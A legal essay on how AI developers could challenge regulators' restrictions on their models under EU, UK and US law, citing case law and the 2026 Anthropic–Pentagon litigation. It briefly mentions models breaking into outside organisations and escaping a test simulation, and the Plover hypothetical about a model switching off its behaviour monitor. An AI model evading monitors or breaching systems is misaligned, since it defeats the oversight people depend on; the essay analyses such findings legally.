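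The procedural rules also offer the best basis for a claim that the Commission has exceeded its powers. They let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, but the Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider broke the Act, meaning one that looks right on an initial view of the evidence. The AI Act does not expressly give the Commission this power over general-purpose models. It authorises the Commission only to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that the Commission used procedural rules to give itself a new power to ban models.

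The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the rules only settle when it may do so. It would also cite *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice let the Commission take interim measures that the law at the time did not mention, because it needed that power to make its final decisions effective. The precedent is strong, but EU legislators have since written interim measures expressly into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and a developer would ask why the legislators left such measures out of the provisions on AI models.

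### Who can sue, and when

The AI Act states that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission makes under it (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). A developer would start in the General Court, which is part of that institution, and could appeal on points of law to the institution's senior court, the Court of Justice.

A company usually challenges a Commission decision through an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can ask the court to cancel the decision because the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or used a power for the wrong purpose. The decision must have binding legal effects, a requirement similar to the second part of the American test in *Bennett*.

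The company to which the Commission addressed the decision can always sue. Anyone else normally has to show that the decision affects them directly and individually, in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. The Court of Justice adopted that test in 1963, when it refused to hear a clementine importer's challenge because anyone could enter the same trade. A European law firm that lost access to a withdrawn model would probably fail the test for the same reason. Legion, the American customer that sued over the export order, had a much better argument for standing.

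A company has two months from the day it receives a Commission decision to challenge it in court, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If the Commission notified a developer on March 3, the developer would have to file by May 13. A company that misses the deadline generally can't challenge the decision later, for instance when the Commission fines it for disobeying.

### Manifest error and the quality of evidence

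When EU judges review a complex technical judgement by the Commission, they look for a manifest error of assessment, which means a mistake serious enough to make the conclusion implausible. They do not ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion, but they have examined the evidence behind such judgements more closely than the phrase "manifest error" suggests.

The leading case is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal, predicting that Tetra Laval would use its power over carton customers to take over the market for those machines. The Commission expected dairies to use many more plastic bottles, but only one of the three independent reports it cited covered plastic packaging for milk, and that report forecast little growth.

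In *Tetra Laval*, the Court of Justice upheld the cancellation of the Commission's ban. It held that judges must check that evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", that it includes everything relevant to a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusion. The Court thought good evidence especially important where a prediction depended on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. Many findings about AI depend on such a chain. For harm to occur, a model must have a dangerous skill, someone must get past its safeguards, and that person must succeed in using the skill outside a test. Under this standard, the Commission would need evidence for each step, and a high test score is evidence only of the first.

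Procedure matters more when judges defer on substance. In a 1991 case, the Technical University of Munich had bought a Japanese electron microscope, and the Commission refused to exempt it from customs duty. The Court of Justice cancelled the refusal partly because the expert group that advised the Commission lacked the necessary expertise and nobody had heard the university's side. A developer could use this case if the Commission relied on cybersecurity experts for a finding about biological viruses. The procedural rules let providers object to independent experts, and a developer that did not object would have a weaker argument in court.

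### Precaution and hypothetical risk

The Commission's best answer to *Tetra Laval* is the precautionary principle, which lets EU institutions act against a serious risk before science has fully established it. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had asked for the ban.

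The court upheld the ban. Officials did not have to wait until people became ill, and they could depart from the committee's conclusion if they gave scientific reasons of at least equal authority. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture. Before acting, they needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed.

UK AISI's simulated takeover of a company network would probably meet that standard as evidence of a cyber risk, if officials explained how the simulation related to real networks. An essay predicting that a future model will deceive its makers would not meet it. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission would also need a serious scientific reason to overrule the scientific panel, which helps a developer whose position the panel supports.

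It is unclear how far the precautionary principle applies to AI. The Treaty mentions it only for environmental policy, although judges have long applied it to health. Biological risks fit that case law well, but hacking fits less easily. The Commission could argue that the AI Act is itself precautionary, because its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety and security.

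### A cancer classification that fell

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. In 2019 the Commission classified some powders containing it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It relied on an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee, which had given great weight to a study in which rats developed lung tumours.

Any dust can harm the lungs if an animal breathes in so much that its lungs can't clear it. The committee therefore had to decide whether the rats' lungs had been so overloaded that the tumours were weak evidence about titanium dioxide itself. It estimated the dust's volume from the density of single solid particles. But the particles tend to clump with gaps between them, so a given weight of dust fills more of the lung than the committee had calculated.

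In November 2022 the General Court cancelled the classification. It held that the committee had made a manifest error by leaving out the clumping, and that the Commission had repeated the error by adopting the committee's opinion. France and the Commission appealed. An advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, thought the General Court had gone too far into the science. On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review on one point, but still upheld the result because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

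The ruling did not establish that titanium dioxide dust is safe, but the precautionary principle was not enough to uphold the classification. The principle can justify acting under scientific uncertainty, but it is a weak justification for ignoring what scientists already know. An AI developer could similarly argue that the Commission ignored a test setting known to affect results. For example, if testers gave a model 40 attempts at each task and the Commission compared its score with those of rivals given one attempt, the Commission would have left out a relevant factor. The case also suggests that blaming the scientific advisers would not help the Commission, since it is responsible for any opinion it adopts.

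Judges have more freedom over the amount of a Commission fine. They review the finding of an infringement for legality, but have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own. A developer that challenges a fine therefore runs some risk of a higher one. In 2007 the General Court slightly increased a fine on the chemical company BASF.

### The first four months of enforcement

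The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's procedural rules followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission first used the powers later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its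 first ones on August 24.

On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the recipients of information requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

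Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq and the Rhein-Zeitung article describe the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision. A company can lawfully ignore a simple request, so it has nothing to challenge. A July amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the same distinction for certain AI systems, such as chatbots built by the developer of the underlying model. Under it, companies need not answer a simple request, but they can ask the Court of Justice to review a request made by formal decision.

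The rules for models do not make that distinction. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, whatever its title. EU courts judge a measure by its effect rather than its title, so a provider had a reasonable argument that it could challenge even a "simple" request. The deadline for challenging a request that arrived on August 24 would have been November 3, which has now passed. If the Commission fined a provider for not replying, it would face the awkward argument that the title it gave the request had suggested a reply was voluntary.

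Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that worried the Commission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests to the two companies concerned the summer incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

The companies can cite Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The breach of Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The Commission can answer that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and that providers of the riskiest models must also deal with risks from "development". The companies' argument is stronger for an unreleased model that got out of a simulation by accident, because its developer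 had not meant to test it in the real world. It would be weak for any model already on sale in the EU.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under these powers, and no developer was publicly known to have challenged a model-risk decision in the EU courts.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has no statutory power over developers. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but the plans it set out in autumn 2026 did not include new powers. Other laws could still give effect to a UK AISI finding. Under the Procurement Act 2023, for example, ministers can bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds. The supplier can appeal to a court, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law.

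UK AISI's published findings might be open to judicial review even though it has no statutory powers. British courts have no equivalent of the APA's final-action rule. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that it could review the City of London's takeover panel, which had no statutory powers, because the panel performed a public function. UK AISI is part of a government department, so it would be hard to argue that it is private. A developer would need the court's permission to bring a claim, and would have to file promptly and within three months at most. The court might still refuse to hear a dispute about a report that had no practical effect on the developer.

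Procedural fairness is probably the developer's best argument. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1970), government inspectors were investigating companies run by the publisher Robert Maxwell. The inspectors could not punish anyone, but the Court of Appeal said they had to let people answer serious criticism before reporting it, because a report can ruin a reputation. The directors still lost, because the inspectors had treated them fairly. Under the American stigma-plus test, a developer that suffered only reputational harm would normally have no right to a hearing.

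The British case closest to a dispute about an AI test is *Eisai v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), in which a drug company challenged advice to limit the use of an Alzheimer's drug in the National Health Service. The institute had calculated the drug's value for money with a computer model, and gave the company a spreadsheet of the model that it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that this was unfair because the company could not change the assumptions and see how the results changed. A developer could use the same reasoning to request the transcripts and scoring program behind a damaging result. UK AISI could answer that its report does not decide who may buy a model, and that releasing the tasks would let developers train on them. A court might order the release of only a sample of the tasks.

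A claim that the finding is irrational would be harder to win. A court will cancel a decision that no reasonable authority could have reached, or one with a serious gap in its reasoning. In 2018 the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, defeated a cut to legal aid fees because ministers had relied on a seriously flawed statistical analysis that they had not disclosed during consultation. But when the Environment Agency used a scientific model to restrict a salmon fisherman's catch in the Severn estuary, the Court of Appeal held in 2016 that its decision was not irrational, and said that judges should defer more to experts on scientific predictions. The fisherman still won his case, because the limits took away most of the value of his fishing rights without compensation.

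UK AISI usually describes the limits of its tests, which makes its reports hard to challenge as irrational. If a minister quoted a test score without those limits and then acted on it, that decision would be easier to challenge.

### The same finding in Luxembourg and Washington

Imagine that officials test a model named Plover on 60 simulated jobs running a hospital's computers. In 18 of them, Plover switches off a program that monitors its behaviour. The developer writes to the officials that in all 18 the monitor had frozen, and that restarting it was part of the job. Without mentioning this explanation, the officials conclude that Plover poses a serious risk of escaping human control, and make the developer withdraw the model. In the European version of this example, the Commission acts under Article 93. For the American version, suppose Congress has passed a law letting an agency withdraw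 any model that presents "a significant risk to public safety", with review under the APA.

The developer would probably win in both the European Union and the United States. The General Court would find that the Commission had left out a relevant factor, as in the titanium dioxide case, and an American judge would reach the same result under *State Farm*. Neither court would normally let the government defend the decision with reasons it first gave in court. The developer would have about ten weeks to file in the EU, but usually up to six years to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in the United States.

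Suppose the officials did answer the letter. They explain that Plover turned the monitor off and never restarted it, and that monitors in real hospitals also freeze, but they admit they can't estimate how often this would hurt anyone. The Commission could rely on *Pfizer*, because it has test results and an explanation, not just conjecture. The American agency would have more trouble with the words "significant risk", which the Supreme Court read strictly in the Benzene case. If Congress had written "will endanger" instead, the agency could rely on *Ethyl*, and the two courts might well agree.

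Under EU law, the developer could also argue that the measure was disproportionate, because proportionality is a general principle that applies even if a statute does not mention it. The Commission would have to show that a milder measure, such as requiring human approval before Plover touched the monitor, would not have been enough. An American court would consider alternatives only if the statute required it or the agency had ignored an obvious one.

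If the officials had published the 18 failures and ordered nothing, the General Court and American courts would probably not hear the case. A British court might, and it could ask whether UK AISI had shown the developer the criticism before publishing it.

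## What a successful challenge can change, and how fast

A developer can win its case and still be unable to sell its model, because the effect of a win depends on the order the judge issues. While a case is pending, a stay suspends the agency's decision, and a preliminary injunction bars officials from carrying it out. In a final ruling, the judge can cancel the decision (vacatur), return it to the agency to reconsider (remand), bar officials from enforcing or repeating it (a permanent injunction), or state that it was unlawful (a declaration). Judges often combine these orders.

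### Cancelling a decision or only sending it back

When an agency has violated the APA, courts usually vacate, or cancel, its decision. But a judge can instead return the decision to the agency without vacating it, so the restriction stays in force while officials correct their mistake. Judges choose between the two by considering how serious the errors are and how much disruption vacatur would cause if the agency might soon make the same decision again. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit left an unlawful environmental decision in place because vacating it could have caused regional blackouts.

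Hesai won its due-process claim in August 2026 but stayed on the Pentagon's list. In the Anthropic case, however, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to leave the designation in force. Judge Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had violated both the substantive and procedural requirements of Section 3252, and that the government had not shown that vacating the designation would harm anyone.

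To get a permanent injunction, a developer must also show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not compensate for it, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. The government argued that Anthropic could not have both vacatur and an injunction for the same harm. Judge Lin answered that vacatur would not stop agencies from resuming the President's ban or retaliating in a new way. An injunction could also cover agencies such as NASA, which had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights but had taken no final action that she could cancel under the APA.

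An order may protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need, but it did not decide whether the same limit applies to vacatur under the APA. This will matter if an agency restricts a whole class of models and only one developer sues.

### Why a win rarely brings compensation

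People can sue the federal government for money only where Congress has allowed it. The APA allows suits for "relief other than money damages". The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim compensation for some wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes claims based on policy judgements, defamation, misrepresentation and interference with contracts. Those exclusions cover most of what a developer would complain about after a mistaken risk finding. The Supreme Court has also made it very hard to sue federal officials personally for violating the Constitution.

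If the government ends its contract with a company, the company can sue for breach, but federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its convenience and pay for work already done, not for expected profits. The main statute on recovering legal fees from the government generally excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees.

The lack of compensation can help a developer show irreparable harm. Courts don't normally treat lost money as irreparable, because the losing party can repay it later. But financial losses can count when nobody will repay them, as they did for Anthropic in Washington.

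### The same finding on a better record

An agency that loses because of poor reasoning or procedure can often reach the same result again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did in *Chenery*. In a 2020 case about the DACA programme for immigrants who arrived as children, the Supreme Court said such an agency can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons.

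A win lasts longer if the agency lacked legal power to act. A finding of retaliation is also hard to cure, because officials would have to persuade a judge that their motive had changed. Judge Lin cancelled the Section 3252 designation and returned it to the Pentagon, but another memorandum would not be enough to revive it. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each of her three grounds (free speech, due process and the APA) would have supported the relief on its own, so the Pentagon would have to address all three.

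An agency can also run out of time to redo a decision. In June 2019 the Supreme Court sent back the Commerce Department's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, because the stated reason was contrived. The department could have tried again, but it had to print the forms and dropped the question within weeks. Officials might likewise abandon a finding about a model if most customers have already replaced it.

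### The stay that Anthropic did not get

The test for a stay comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case. The company must make a strong showing that it is likely to win, and it must show that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The court also considers harm to the other side and the public interest, and treats these two factors as one when the other side is the government.

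The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 refused to suspend the FASCSA designation without deciding whether Anthropic was likely to win. The judges called the questions Anthropic raised "novel and difficult" and accepted that it would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they considered that harm mainly financial. In their view, a hearing mattered to Anthropic only as a way to keep its contracts, and the company had not shown that the dispute had stopped it from speaking.

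The judges also cited Anthropic's own statements against it. Amodei had told the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told employees that the company was number two in the app store. A developer in this position needs to reassure its customers, but doing so can weaken its argument in court that it is losing them.

The D.C. Circuit weighed this harm against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war. The court thought a stay would force the Pentagon to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want. This argument is not very convincing for the Pentagon's own purchases, because a stay would not have required anyone to buy Claude. It is more convincing for contractors, because the designation gave the Pentagon a quick way to keep Claude out of their military work.

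The government had also argued that FASCSA does not let the court grant stays at all, but the judges left that question open. If the government is right, a supplier excluded under FASCSA can't get the exclusion suspended before judgment, however weak the evidence against it. The court did agree to hear Anthropic's case quickly.

### Relief in California

Thirteen days earlier, Judge Lin had reached the opposite result on the other designation. The tests for a stay and a preliminary injunction are similar, but she examined Anthropic's legal claims and found that the company would probably win. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) stopped agencies from carrying out the President's ban and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. It left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful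 means.

A company that gets a preliminary injunction normally must post security in case the order turns out to be wrong. Judge Lin set the amount at $100. She also delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek relief from the Ninth Circuit. The order took effect on April 2, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

Anthropic was therefore protected from one designation but not the other. MeriTalk reported in April that the company was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

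In August, Judge Lin made the protection Anthropic had under her March order permanent. The case summary for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the relief as a declaration, an injunction and vacatur. She refused the government's request for another seven-day delay because it had obeyed the March order for more than five months without identifying any harm. That is good evidence that the order did not harm agencies such as the Treasury, but weaker evidence about the military, because the FASCSA designation still let the Pentagon exclude Claude during those months.

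### What remains in force

In late November 2026, the restrictions stood as follows:

- The FASCSA designation was in force. It covers the Pentagon's own purchases and its contractors' work for it.
- The Section 3252 designation had no effect, because Judge Lin had cancelled it.
- Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic had no effect either.
- The agencies that had acted on the President's order could no longer enforce it, though they could still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.
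- Commerce had withdrawn the June export order but could impose a new one.

Under the surviving designation, contractors with FASCSA terms in their contracts may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm also points out that the government "only had to win once". When an agency has two overlapping powers, it can use both against a supplier, who then has to win both challenges.

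The government normally has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment, so its deadline to appeal the August ruling would have been October 26. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, writing on November 13, mentions no appeal, so the California relief may be final. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if the court agrees to a rehearing, the designation would remain in place until Anthropic won a stay or a final ruling.

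### Court time and model lifetimes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a frontier model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares that period with the time between each restriction and the events that followed it.

| Event | Days after the restriction began | Multiple of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Export order withdrawn | 18 | 0.4 |
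| Preliminary injunction in California | 23 | 0.5 |
| Stay refused in Washington | 36 | 0.7 |
| Judgment in California | 177 | 3.6 |
| Judgment in Washington | 206 | 4.2 |

If the Pentagon had restricted a single new model on its release day, the California injunction would have taken effect on day 30. A model with a seven-week lead would then have had 19 days of that lead left. By the time of either final judgment, several other models would probably have taken the lead, one after another.

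Anthropic's win was still useful after 177 days because the designation applied to the whole company, including models it had not yet released. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both came out while the cases were pending. A finding about one model's hacking skills would matter much less by then, though an older model can still be valuable. Many customers prefer a cheaper or familiar model to the newest one, and a business that has built its product around a model may use it for years.

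An early hearing date is a poor guide to when a company will get a decision. The court in Washington expedited the case and heard argument on May 19, 41 days after refusing the stay, but took another 129 days to decide. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows that the judges asked for more briefs two days after the hearing. They then combined the case with Anthropic's second petition, which led to further briefs until August 3.

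### When the restriction ends before the case

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If an agency withdraws a restriction, a challenge to it may become moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. An agency might therefore avoid an unfavourable precedent by restricting a model for a few weeks and lifting the restriction before judgment.

Two rules make that harder. Under the first, an agency that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that it is "absolutely clear" the conduct will not recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took an American off the No Fly List while he was suing and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because officials might still list him again if he did the same things in the future. Judge Lin applied this rule against the government,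 which was still defending its measures against Anthropic and would not agree to an order forbidding them.

The second rule covers disputes over restrictions that end too soon for full court review, if there is a reasonable expectation that the same company will face the same restriction again. In a 2016 case about government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full review, so the 18-day export order would easily meet the rule's time requirement.

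Anthropic would also have had a good argument on the second part, since Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the order and had obtained commitments about future models. Legion, its customer, would have had a harder time showing that it would again depend on a restricted model. Even in a suit by Anthropic, a court would be more willing to decide whether using a model remotely is an export, since any release could raise that question, than whether one jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious. But a plaintiff has to keep the case going, and Legion dropped its suit a week after the order ended.

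### Faster rulings and thin records

Developers have a strong case for quick review. A final judgment after six months may come too late to make a difference for the restricted model, and the government won't compensate the developer for lost sales. If judges routinely wait for a full record, an agency with weak evidence can still keep a model off the market for most of its most valuable period.

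The argument against ruling quickly is that a judge in the third week of a case knows very little, and early factual claims may be wrong. The government's account of what Anthropic could do to Claude changed within a week in March, and in May the government wrote to the D.C. Circuit to update statements in its brief and a declaration. A developer's early account of its own model could also be wrong.

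Courts can move fast when the evidence is ready. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case 30 days after agreeing to hear it, though a lower court had already spent seven months on it. Congress could help courts move faster by making an emergency restriction on a model expire after 30 days unless the agency had disclosed its evidence and reasons to the developer. The agency would then have to prepare its record early, but it might write a hasty one.

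How much risk a judge should take also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. Nobody can recall published weights, so a judge has good reason to leave an order against publishing them in place for a few weeks, even if the evidence for it is weak, and to decide the case quickly. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the judge could let existing customers keep using it with the disputed feature switched off.
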